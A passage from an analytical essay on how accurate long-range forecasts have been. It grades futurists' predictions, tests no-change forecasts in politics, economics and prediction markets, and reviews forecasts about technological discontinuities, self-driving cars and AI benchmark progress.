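Most of the other futurists' predictions were too vague to grade or concerned dates still to come, and Luu found that almost none of those he could check were correct. Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited the same Wikipedia list as evidence of 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as essentially correct.

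Luu thinks most of these people failed because they knew too little about the subjects they discussed and pushed one big idea too far. Dixon knew that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. He was roughly right about the cost but didn't account for mobile phones and faster connections, which he also expected to spread quickly. The physicist Gerard O'Neill studied his predecessors' mistakes and noticed that they had underestimated how quickly spaceflight would develop, so he predicted many space colonies by about 2010.

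For comparison, Luu also looked at people he remembered as good forecasters. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, had made nine predictions in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years, and Luu gave him 4.5 out of 9. Luu concluded that deep knowledge of a field explains the difference in accuracy. That may be true, but Yegge's predictions covered a much shorter period than the futurists' did, and Luu admits that choosing people from memory could bias the comparison. He had chosen the futurists without knowing their records.

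### How the same prediction gets different grades

Karnofsky and Luu disagree partly because they treat vague statements differently. In an article about life in 2019, written for the Toronto Star at the end of 1983, Asimov expected the effects of waste and pollution to become more obvious and harder to bear, and people to try harder to deal with them. He also hoped that better technology would by then be helping to reverse the damage.

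Arb marked this prediction as clearly right. Some evidence supports that score, since atmospheric carbon dioxide rose from about 343 to 411 parts per million between 1983 and 2019, and nearly every country joined the Paris climate agreement. Luu declined to grade it because it was only a forecast that an existing trend would grow somewhat. The air in American cities became much cleaner, so someone judging by that could have marked the prediction wrong.

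Luu has the better argument. Asimov named no quantity and gave no threshold, and his last sentence expresses a hope. If he had predicted that carbon dioxide would pass 400 parts per million by 2019, everyone would have given him the same score. But Luu's rule makes his percentages lower than Arb's even for an equally good forecaster, because throwing out vague statements leaves mostly specific ones, which are harder to get right.

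A commenter on *dan luu on futurist predictions*, a forum post that replies to the review, was at first annoyed that Luu criticised futurists for being too certain but refused to grade anyone who expressed doubt. On reflection, the commenter agreed with him about forecasts that use the word "may". Confident forecasts can be checked for accuracy and probabilities for calibration, but statements that something may happen can't establish a track record.

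Arb's scores sometimes look too harsh. A 1986 book published under Clarke's name predicted that large-scale fish farming would help feed the world by 2019. Arb marked this wrong, although by then farms supplied about half the fish people ate. In 1960 Clarke wrote that surgeons would "certainly" one day operate on patients a world away. Arb gave this undated claim a deadline of 1997 and marked it wrong, noting that remote surgery is rare. But in 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gall bladder of a patient in France.

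Some scores have changed after readers objected. Heinlein predicted in 1949 that a giant radar network with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb first scored this as correct because of autopilots and military command aircraft. A reader called it a complete miss, arguing that Heinlein had meant central control of every flight, and Arb's data collector agreed to change the score to ambiguous.

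Two other readers of Heinlein disagree even more sharply about his predictions for 2000. Justin Rye judged them laughably inaccurate in 1997, while the novelist John C. Wright, in *Robert Heinlein’s Famous Predictions*, found them "on the whole, both bold and accurate". Wright graded generously, giving his second-highest grade to imperfect predictions whose opposite would seem absurd.

Near misses also explain part of the dispute, but not all of it. Arb marked 171 of the three writers' predictions right, 218 wrong and 69 ambiguous. Excluding the ambiguous ones, 44% were right. Counting them all as wrong lowers the figure to 37%, still several times what Luu found for his futurists.

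The score for Kurzweil's predictions depends on how several people's ratings are combined. Karnofsky cites a 2020 exercise in which volunteers rated 105 predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Of all the individual ratings, 12% were "true" and 52% were "false". Luu objected that 12% is not the share of predictions that came true, because volunteers could choose which predictions to skip. *dan luu on futurist predictions* gives a recount that excludes nine volunteers who skipped many predictions.

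| Rule for calling a prediction true | Predictions out of 105 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating below 1.5 | 3 | 3% |
| Middle rating is 1 | 6 | 6% |
| Average rating below 2 | 8 | 8% |
| Most common rating is 1 | 14 | 13% |

Luu's preferred rule is the strictest. If eight of ten people rate a prediction 1, meaning true, and the other two rate it 5, the prediction averages 1.8 and fails. Something similar happened to Kurzweil's claim that cochlear implants would be very effective and widely used. Its most common rating was 1, but its average was about 2.5, presumably because people disagreed about what "widely used" meant. Kurzweil was still wrong far more often than right under every rule in the table.

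An AI system can apply one rule consistently, but it does not remove the vagueness. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had OpenAI's o1 model find and score the predictions in Asimov's Toronto Star article. In the run he reported, o1 found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb. Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring o1's scores closer to Arb's, which were generally more lenient, so the agreement is partly a result of those adjustments. The number of predictions o1 found also varied from 12 to 17 between runs. Spicer presents this as a trial of the method, and one article is too little evidence for any new conclusion about Asimov.

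### Bold claims and safe ones

Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about how much credit bold forecasts deserve. Karnofsky considers Asimov's 44% score impressive because many of his predictions were detailed and far from obvious. Luu found that Kurzweil's few correct predictions were mostly safe ones, such as his prediction that no great economic collapse would stop growth. Luu sees no reason to excuse a forecaster's misses for being bold if none of the correct predictions were bold.

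An overall percentage doesn't show how accurate a forecaster's bold predictions are. Suppose someone makes 20 safe predictions, of which 80% come true, and 20 bold ones, of which 5% do. They are right 17 times out of 40, or 42.5%, which is close to the record of Asimov or Clarke, but their bold predictions are nearly always wrong. Heinlein's record roughly fits this pattern, while Asimov's does not.

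The results also depend on whose forecasts are scored. Luu's futurists made their names with dramatic visions of the future, and may be worse forecasters than average for that reason. Karnofsky's writers became known for other work, but their fame may still depend partly on their foresight. A story that imagines the future badly can age badly, and readers may have dropped the writers of such stories before anyone spoke of a Big Three.

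Karnofsky admits that there is no clear standard for a good score. To judge Asimov's 44%, one would need to know how often equally bold claims by people with no foresight come true. If the answer is 10%, Asimov did very well, but if it is 45%, he did no better than guessing. None of these studies measured that rate. The best evidence of Asimov's foresight comes from only ten predictions, the difficult technical ones with definite dates. Five were right, one was wrong and four were ambiguous, which is encouraging.

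Luu is more convincing about what the scores can support, because the share of vague statements that a friendly reader would accept doesn't predict how often precise forecasts will come true. His criticism doesn't refute Karnofsky's more modest claim that thoughtful people can sometimes see a few decades ahead. Karnofsky also expects people who weigh evidence for thousands of hours and state probabilities to do better than writers who guessed. Luu doubts that stating a probability helps if the person doesn't understand the subject. Studies of older forecasts can't settle this disagreement because those forecasters rarely gave probabilities.

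### Feasibility, timing and social effects

Arb's scores partly test Muehlhauser's impression that futurists judge feasibility better than timing or social effects. Arb separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture, so subtracting one group's results from the total gives the other group's record.

| | What technology can do | Technology with economy or culture |
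|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 right (73%) | 12 of 37 right (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 right (51%) | 44 of 110 right (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 right (41%) | 5 of 26 right (19%) |

All three writers did better on predictions about technology alone, as Muehlhauser would expect. The real gap is probably larger, because Arb also marked technical predictions wrong if they came true too late. Three writers are a small sample, but the result fits the histories of the Picturephone and the supersonic airliner, which engineers could build but too few people wanted.

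The evidence on timing is mixed. Kurzweil's predicted dates were usually too early, and Karnofsky calls him too aggressive overall. But Fye and her colleagues found that forecasts overestimated the time an event would take about as often as they underestimated it. Famous futurists may therefore be more prone to predicting events too early than people who write technology forecasts for governments and companies.

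None of these studies tested Muehlhauser's other claim, that educated opinion "almost always massively underestimates" what will become feasible. All of them sampled people who had published predictions, and most educated people never write down what they think will be impossible. He also relies partly on technologies, such as human-level AI, whose feasibility is still unsettled. For these, he looks at whether informed opinion has been moving toward thinking them possible. His guess that they are feasible may be sensible, but it isn't evidence that the doubters were wrong.

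According to a reader's summary in the comments on *Futurism's Track Record*, Paul Milo's book *Your Flying Car Awaits* (2009) supports the opposite view, that forecasters are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. But the book's subtitle says it is about "dead-wrong predictions of the twentieth century", so Milo, like people who collect foolish remarks by doubters, chose his cases because they were wrong. Such a collection can't show how often optimism turns out to be justified.

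Arb's data give Milo's view some better support. Clarke's misses include passengers routinely flying at twice the speed of sound in 2019, aircraft carrying nearly all freight, and cars that never need a tune-up. Both generalisations could still be true, because they concern different people. Muehlhauser is describing educated people in general, who may dismiss a new technology without much thought, while Milo is describing people who publish predictions, usually because they expect something to happen.

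### Who scored the forecasts that nothing would change?

None of these studies scored forecasts of no change as a group, though Arb's data include a few. The 1986 book under Clarke's name said that there would be no tangible progress in space exploration between 1973 and 1993. Arb marked this right and rated it difficult, though Voyager 2 flew past Neptune in 1989 and the Hubble telescope went into orbit in 1990. The book also said that cinemas were unlikely ever to use the giant IMAX format of the time for ordinary feature films, and Arb marked this wrong.

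Scorers also tend to give little credit to correct forecasts that something won't change or happen. Karnofsky was less impressed by Clarke's correct predictions that progress would be unexciting and Heinlein's that nobody would travel through time. This makes sense in a test of imagination, but it means a cautious forecaster can be right repeatedly and still seem unimpressive.

The failure rate of predicted changes doesn't show how often forecasts of little change are right. Arb marked 218 of 389 predictions wrong, so someone who had denied all of them would have been right 56% of the time. But denying a particular change is different from predicting that little will change. In 1964 Asimov expected cars to hover, and although they don't, they have changed a great deal since then. Writers about the future also seldom mention the many things they expect to stay the same, so nobody can score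 those expectations.

The closest thing in Luu's review to a scored set of no-change forecasts is the record of the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all 23 of his public bets that had come due. Caplan usually waits for someone to predict something dramatic and then bets against it. His record shows that he is good at recognising rash claims, but because he chooses which bets to take, it doesn't measure how often no-change forecasts in general succeed. He was also lucky at least once. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 1 January 2020, and Britain left on 31 January that year.

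## How often forecasts of no change are right

Forecasts of no change did well when researchers scored them in politics, economics and betting markets, mostly on questions that came due within a few years. They do much worse over long periods and for quantities that are already growing.

### Tetlock's experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test and published it in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Between 1984 and 2003 he collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists. According to *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on the book, experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes for each question. For example, they might predict whether a government would lose, retain or strengthen its position at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between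 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with those of an imaginary chimp that gave every outcome the same chance, and with rules that required no knowledge of the subject. Some of these rules projected the recent past forward. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that the average expert did slightly better than the chimp and slightly worse than the rules that predicted more of the same. The experts overestimated the probability that the status quo would change, according to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site. Specialists overestimated the chance of rare events more than well-informed people from other fields did.

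"More of the same" can still mean a lot of change. If the economy has been growing 2.5% a year, a forecast that growth will stay between 1.75% and 3.25% is a no-change forecast about growth but a same-trend forecast about the size of the economy. At 2.5% a year, the economy would be 28% larger after ten years.

The simple rules were far from the best forecasters in the study. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, points out that the experts lost narrowly to the simple rules but by a wide margin to statistical models that combined several past values. The review also mentions an objection from Bryan Caplan, the economist who had won all his bets against dramatic predictions. Caplan thought Tetlock had been too hard on the experts, partly because he left out easy questions, on which they would have beaten the chimp comfortably. That is a fair point about the chimp, but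 it doesn't help the experts much against a rule that predicts no change, which also gets most easy questions right.

How often forecasts of no change are right depends largely on which questions are chosen. Kokotajlo notes that in the later tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. This excluded questions such as whether France would invade Belgium that year. Including a thousand such questions could push the success rate of no-change forecasts above 99% without providing any information about the harder cases.

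### The last value in economics

Economists have tested the no-change forecast on quantities they did not choose for their uncertainty. In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff compared the leading models of exchange rates with a forecast that the rate would stay where it was. None of the models did reliably better over periods of up to a year, even though Meese and Rogoff gave them the actual later values of variables such as interest rates, which a real forecaster would have had to predict.

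Exchange rates are hard to predict partly because people trade on their predictions. If traders could tell that the dollar would be worth more next month, they would buy dollars now and push the price up, so the latest price already includes much of what they know.

Most economic quantities are easier to predict than that, but the last value is still a respectable forecast. In 2018 the researcher Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues ran the M4 forecasting contest, which used 100,000 series of figures from business, economics, population statistics and other fields. One benchmark repeated the last value, adjusted for the season. Its average error on the contest's percentage measure was 13.6%, compared with 11.4% for the winner. Only one of the six entries that relied purely on machine learning beat the benchmark. The forecasts extended at most six years ahead, and usually two or less.

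A no-change forecast can also do well for years and then fail badly. In 2001 Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian found that the past year's inflation predicted American inflation over the coming year at least as well as standard economic models did. Consumer prices rose 1.4% in 2020, so their rule would have predicted 1.4% for 2021, but prices rose 7.0% that year.

### Why most prediction markets end in "No"

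In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a "Yes" contract costs 30 cents, traders give the event roughly a 30% chance. The two largest prediction markets are Kalshi and Polymarket.

Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, examined 41.6 million trades on Kalshi. Among trades on questions about one company or person, 69.1% were on questions that ended in No. For questions about broad quantities such as inflation or share indexes, the figure was 61.6%. These figures count each trade once, so heavily traded questions count for more, and they leave out politics and sport.

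The answer to a forecasting question is often No, partly because of how people write the questions. A question needs a deadline, and if a minister resigns the day after it, the answer is still No. It also has to name an exact event, so if a company launches a different product from the one named, the answer is No again. Reversing the wording would reverse the answer, since "Will the minister resign by June?" usually ends in No and "Will the minister still be in office in June?" usually ends in Yes.

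Many questions also come in sets. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts that belonged to 12,403 events, or about 3.7 contracts per event. One event was the Oscar for best actress, with a separate contract for each candidate. If every event had exactly one winner, the share of contracts ending in No would be

1 − 12,403 / 46,282 ≈ 73%.

The real share will differ because some events allow several winners. For example, the head of the Federal Reserve might use several phrases from a list at one press conference. But the rate of No can be high even when something happens every time, as with the Oscars, where someone wins each year and the other nominees lose.

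Knowing that No usually wins is worth nothing to a trader if the price already allows for it. Suppose an event has a 2% chance, and a No contract costs 98 cents. The buyer gains 2 cents if the event doesn't happen and loses 98 cents if it does, so the average profit in cents is

0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 98 = 0.

The buyer wins 98 bets in 100 and ends up where he started.

Real prices don't allow for it completely, because some traders pay too much for Yes. Before the Super Bowl in February 2026, the Kalshi price implied about a 77% chance that the actor Mark Wahlberg would attend. The price stayed near that level until the day of the game, but he didn't attend. The traders who had posted offers and waited for others to accept them made $1.18 million on that question. Across all the questions about single companies and people, Bartlett and O'Hara found that such traders won on 63.4% of contracts.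 They gained 16.3 cents when they won and lost 23.1 cents when they lost, for an average profit of 1.9 cents. According to Investment Officer, Felix Reichenbach and Martin Walther studied 124 million Polymarket trades and also found that people trade Yes too much.

The same tendency may explain why contracts on unlikely outcomes are often overpriced. On Kalshi, Bürgi and colleagues found that buyers of contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) reports a weaker and less consistent pattern in 588 million Polymarket trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% when each question counted equally, but gained 4.1% when each event, which can include many questions, counted equally. Events with many questions tended to have the worst returns on unlikely outcomes, and they count for less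 in the second calculation.

Backing the likely outcome earned little. Purchases at 90 cents or more, which include many bets that something won't happen, returned between 0.3 and 0.8% before fees, depending on how they were counted. Those returns don't account for how long the money was tied up. Someone who waits six months to earn 0.8% would do better with a savings account that pays 3% a year. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* that taxes, trading costs and the risk that the market will settle a question wrongly often make small pricing errors not worth correcting.

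Market prices are generally accurate, but political questions may be an exception. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that political prices on Kalshi and Polymarket are often too close to 50%. In those cases, the more likely outcome, which is often the status quo, happens more often than its price implies. This is consistent with Tetlock's finding that people expect too much political change.

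### Being right 98% of the time

Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, whatever happened the year before. Someone who says "not this year" every year will be right 98% of the time. But the chance that the event happens at least once within 50 years is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

Both figures describe the same event. A good record with yearly forecasts is therefore no reason to say "not in my lifetime".

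The Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecaster who says 0% every year from one who correctly says 2%. Their expected scores are

0%: 0.98 × 0² + 0.02 × 1² = 0.0200

2%: 0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02 × 0.98² = 0.0196.

The second forecaster's score is better by only 0.0004. There is also a 36% chance that nothing happens in 50 years, in which case the first forecaster gets a perfect score and looks better.

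The expected Brier score is worse than the best possible one by the square of the error in the probability. If an event has a 2% chance of happening, a forecast of 10% worsens the expected score by 0.08², or 0.0064, which is sixteen times the increase from a forecast of 0%. Forecasters can therefore get good Brier scores on rare events by ignoring them, and may do worse by overestimating their probability.

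A logarithmic score penalizes the two mistakes differently. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better. If the event happens, someone who gave it 2% scores −ln(0.02), or 3.9, and someone who gave it 0.1% scores 6.9. The penalty grows without limit as the stated probability approaches zero, so a forecaster who gave 0% to an event that happened gets an infinite score, which no later forecasts can offset.

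| Yearly forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0200 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.0200 | 0.139 |
| 2% (correct) | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| 10% | 0.0260 | 0.149 |

Whether an infinite penalty is excessive for someone who was right for decades depends on what people do with the forecast. Suppose a flood would cause $10 million of damage, and a barrier that would prevent all of it costs $100,000 a year. If the chance of a flood is 2% a year, the expected damage is $200,000 a year, so the barrier is worth buying. A town that believes the chance is zero won't buy it, and will save $100,000 a year until a flood costs it $10 million, which is probably more than it will have saved. A town that believes the chance is 10% will buy the barrier, so its mistake does no harm at this price. The mistake would do harm if the barrier cost $500,000 a year, because the town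 would still buy it.

Scott Alexander's 2022 essay "Heuristics That Almost Always Work" describes people who always expect nothing unusual, such as a security guard who decides that every noise is the wind and a futurist who dismisses every supposed breakthrough. Both are nearly always right, but Alexander suggests that a rock with the usual answer written on it could replace either of them. The guard's employer pays him to catch the rare burglar, and he would mistake the burglar for the wind.

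Alexander also worries that other people will count each such expert's answer as a separate piece of evidence. If ten of them say no out of habit, their agreement gives no more information than the base rate does, because they would have said no in any case.

His essay doesn't show that the habit produces bad forecasts, and a guard who called the police at every noise would be wrong far more often. The rock lacks what Tetlock called discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Someone who says 2% every year is perfectly calibrated in this example but has no discrimination. A useful expert would say 1% in most years and 30% in the few when there was a reason for concern. Finding out whether an expert can do this takes many forecasts, including some about events that happened.

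### Solar power and the flat line

A no-change forecast can look accurate for decades when it concerns a rare event, but it fails much sooner when it concerns a quantity that grows every year. The usual example comes from the International Energy Agency, which advises governments and publishes long-range projections in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*.

In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030, according to a 2024 article in The Economist. That meant adding about 10.5 gigawatts a year, not much more than the 7 or 8 installed in 2009. The world passed 244 gigawatts in 2016, and in 2024 alone it added about 600. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, became known for a chart comparing the projections in successive editions of the agency's World Energy Outlook with actual installations.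 In edition after edition, projected yearly additions started from a new, higher level and then stayed roughly flat, while actual additions kept climbing.

If yearly additions of solar power stay flat, total capacity still grows by the same amount each year, so an analyst could easily have thought a forecast of flat additions reasonable. But extending the growth in additions would also have been risky. Additions rose from about 0.3 gigawatts in 2000 to 17 in 2010. The table shows what three simple forecasts based on those figures would have given for 2020.

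| Forecast of additions in 2020, made from 2010 | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Same level as 2010 | 17 |
| Same gain as in the previous ten years | 34 |
| Same percentage growth as in the previous ten years | about 960 |
| Actual additions | about 140 |

The no-change forecast was too low by a factor of eight, and the forecast of constant percentage growth was too high by a factor of seven. Both forecasts extend a trend, so the criticism that the agency should have extended the trend is incomplete unless it specifies which one.

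The agency replies to its critics that the scenarios were never forecasts. Its main scenario projected what would happen under the policies that governments had adopted or announced, so that they could see where those policies led. Governments then strengthened their support for solar power, a change that the scenario had excluded on purpose. It is therefore partly unfair to score the scenarios as predictions.

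It doesn't explain all of the gap, though. The cost of electricity from large new solar plants fell by about 85% between 2010 and 2020, and cheaper panels would have increased sales even under the old policies. The errors also went in the same direction year after year, which should have led the agency to doubt its cost assumptions. The agency also publishes shorter-term outlooks that it does call forecasts, and it repeatedly had to raise those for solar too. In any case, many investors and officials used the scenario as their estimate of how much solar power to expect.

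### How often trends break upward

Solar power grew quickly for decades without any single leap, but a forecast that a trend will continue can also fail because one advance takes a measure far above its earlier path. AI Impacts looked for such discontinuities in 37 trends. Grace (2020) reports that it found ten events that each clearly equalled more than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and five that each clearly equalled between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events departed from the trend by at least ten years, but the trend had been too unclear for the departure to mean much.

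The first atomic bombs are among the ten. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from about half the power of the same weight of TNT to about twice, and in 1945 they jumped to about 4,500 times. The oldest case is the Pyramid of Djoser. People had taken seven thousand years to go from structures 5 metres high to ones 13 metres high, and then the Egyptians built one of 62.5 metres and, within about a century, one of 146.5 metres. A forecast that the record height would not change would have been wrong in Djoser's time, but the same forecast made after the 146.5-metre pyramid would have been right for nearly four thousand years.

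Some of the jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. Airplanes became a little faster and flew a little farther each year, but they could not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown made the crossing in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace thinks someone who tracked the speed of rockets could have foreseen a similar jump when the first intercontinental missiles arrived. A break in one trend may therefore be predictable from another.

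A large discontinuity may also matter little. The steamship Great Eastern of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it apparently never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph, in the same year, worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words. Conversely, AI Impacts found no clear discontinuity in the price of books after the printing press, and AlexNet, the 2012 program that drew researchers to deep learning, was only a few years ahead of a short earlier trend in labelling images.

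As with the airspeed record, the size of a jump depends heavily on how one draws the earlier trend. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend in the size of British warships, measured by tonnage or by the weight of water it displaced. But warships had been growing faster and faster, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a trend that continues this acceleration. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an investigation by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, used length and found that no ship was longer until 1899, 41 years later.

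### Why there is no clean base rate

AI Impacts found at least one large, clear discontinuity in 32% of the trends it studied, but selection bias means this figure can't be used as the chance that a new technology will have one. According to a commenter who had worked on the study, the group mostly began with cases that somebody had suggested because they looked discontinuous, then dropped the less promising ones. The group was open about this and was looking for examples rather than a rate. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts calls the base rate of large discontinuities low.

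Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had shown a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the 50 (24%) as "big" discontinuities. He guessed that closer study would confirm a third of those as large and clear by AI Impacts' standard, which is 4 out of 50, or roughly 10%.

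To estimate the timing, he counted how long each technology had taken to reach its first big discontinuity, starting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. Leaving out printing, the average was 88 years, so he put the yearly chance of a discontinuity at about 1% for a technology that has one at all. Counting from the first mention of each technology, however ancient, raised the average to 1,055 years and lowered the yearly chance to 0.1%. This method leaves out technologies that have not yet had a discontinuity, and including them would make the average longer.

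Sempere's list is a better sample than AI Impacts' trends, but his judgments are much rougher. He admits that his interest in discontinuities may have led him to see too many. For example, he counts radar because it improved so fast during the Second World War, though each version was only somewhat better than the last. When participants in *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* used a figure of 5%, Sempere objected that his own rate for big discontinuities was much higher. But his 24% and their 5% may not measure the same thing, since he called a discontinuity "big" if it struck him as big.

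Another commenter on Sempere's post doubts that the distinction is useful. The commenter argues that, with enough hindsight, someone can find a smooth line behind almost any upheaval, because a few specialists were watching some number rise. It may be better to ask whether the change was sudden for everyone else. European ships improved gradually for the people who built them, but the change was sudden for the Aztecs. This is a good objection if the aim is to judge how much warning the public will get, but it makes counting even harder because a change can be sudden for one group and slow for another.

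Anyone estimating the probability of a big discontinuity in a particular technology also has to decide whether to treat it as a broad field or a narrow one. The commenter from AI Impacts pointed out that some entries on Sempere's list were as broad as robotics and others as narrow as condoms, and that a broad field has more chances to contain a jump. Sempere checked and found big discontinuities in 24% of both the broad and the narrow entries, but there were so few cases that a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

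These choices greatly affect the final estimate. If 10% of technologies ever have a large discontinuity, and those that do have a 1% chance each year, a given technology has about a 4% chance of one within 50 years. If the share is 24% instead, the chance is about 9%. For artificial intelligence, Sempere raised the figures to 30% and 2% a year, which gives about 19%. He said he had not done this "in a principled way".

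A new technology may have no earlier trend to compare it with, because the measure of progress had always been zero. The first machine of its kind is then infinitely many years ahead of the earlier rate of progress, so AI Impacts treats such cases separately. The Wrights' first flight was such a case if one measures how far a person had flown in a controlled, powered airplane, but not if one measures the speed of travel, since trains were already faster.

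## Forecasts about artificial intelligence put to the test

Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s expected far too much from artificial intelligence too soon, as did car executives around 2017 when they forecast self-driving cars. Since 2021, people forecasting scores on AI tests have more often guessed too low.

### Simon, Good and Minsky

In a 1957 talk Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, said that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics valued. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be tackling the hardest problems of science by 1978. In 1970 he gave a later date, expecting an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years.

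Muehlhauser (2016) read past AI forecasts in their original context for Open Philanthropy, partly to see whether AI's history of hype is a reason to discount current ones. He concluded that the hype of 1956 to 1973 was real but that people often exaggerate it. An often-cited example is Simon's claim in 1960 that machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" within twenty years. That forecast was wrong, but in the same passage Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest advantage over machines, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with people face to face.

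Life magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The reporter made errors elsewhere in the article, calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and claiming that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could roam the Moon for months. But Minsky was not a cautious forecaster even without the Life quotation. He had written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

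Other researchers were more careful. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. The 50 years ended in 2022 without such a computer, so about six in ten were too optimistic.

These failures are weaker evidence against current forecasts than they might seem, because the record contains one large error by a small group of colleagues rather than seventy years of independent errors. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed the possibility that human-level AI might arrive soon, partly because they had learned from the earlier mistakes. The next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems", programs that did one narrow job for a company.

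### Cars that would drive themselves

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has for years displayed a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by about 2017. Eighteen of them had deadlines up to the end of 2025. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reports that none of the eighteen had come true, on time or late. This is a very bad record, although Brooks chose the list to illustrate hype, and executives who are raising money or selling cars have reasons to promise early dates.

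Whether self-driving cars have arrived depends partly on what "self-driving" means. By the end of 2025 Google's sister company Waymo was carrying passengers in five American cities with nobody in the driver's seat, and a passenger might reasonably say that the driverless taxi has arrived. But Waymo's cars request help from remote staff in uncertain situations. When the power failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that the staff fell behind and stationary cars blocked intersections. Brooks counts only cars that need no such help, which is what the executives had promised.

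### Brooks's own predictions

Brooks published his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has promised to review them every year until 2050. Here are five of them.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A driverless taxi picks up and drops off anywhere in part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offered something close in 2024 |
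| A "next big thing" in AI follows deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Large language models, 2023 |
| Companies deploy a conversational agent that keeps long-term context | 2025 | Not yet, according to Brooks |
| Tourists fly to the edge of space more than once a week | Between 2022 and 2026 | Both companies have paused flights |

Brooks says his predictions have held up well and that, if anything, he was too optimistic. His claim that they have held up well should be discounted somewhat, because a prediction that something will happen "no earlier than 2027" can fail only if it happens sooner. If electric cars never reach 30% of American sales, Brooks will still have been right, but someone who planned around 2027 would have been badly misled.

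In grading his own forecasts, Brooks admits that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" what he had predicted for 2032, eight years later. He doesn't count this as a miss, because people help the cars remotely and passengers can't always choose where to get out. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) applies a looser standard to another prediction, that fifty large cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. He counts services like Waymo's and still expects to be right. By that standard, his 2032 prediction would probably have failed.

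He may have scored his forecast about conversation too harshly. ChatGPT has been able to save details from earlier chats since 2024, so another scorer might give him at least half a point.

Brooks's forecasts did well against those of the executives, and his record supports his view that deploying machines in the physical world takes longer than enthusiasts expect. It supports his views on software less strongly. He correctly expected something new in AI from 2023, but says he had no idea it would be language models.

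### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score by a computer program on MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best program at the time could solve 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress. In June 2022 Google's Minerva scored 50.3%, close to their forecast for 2025.

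Google announced Minerva on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted for the forecast. If it had announced Minerva a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The same forecasters also predicted how well image-recognition programs would resist deliberately altered pictures, but progress on that was slower than they expected.

A larger test began the same summer, when the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for a tournament about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability that each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

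| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
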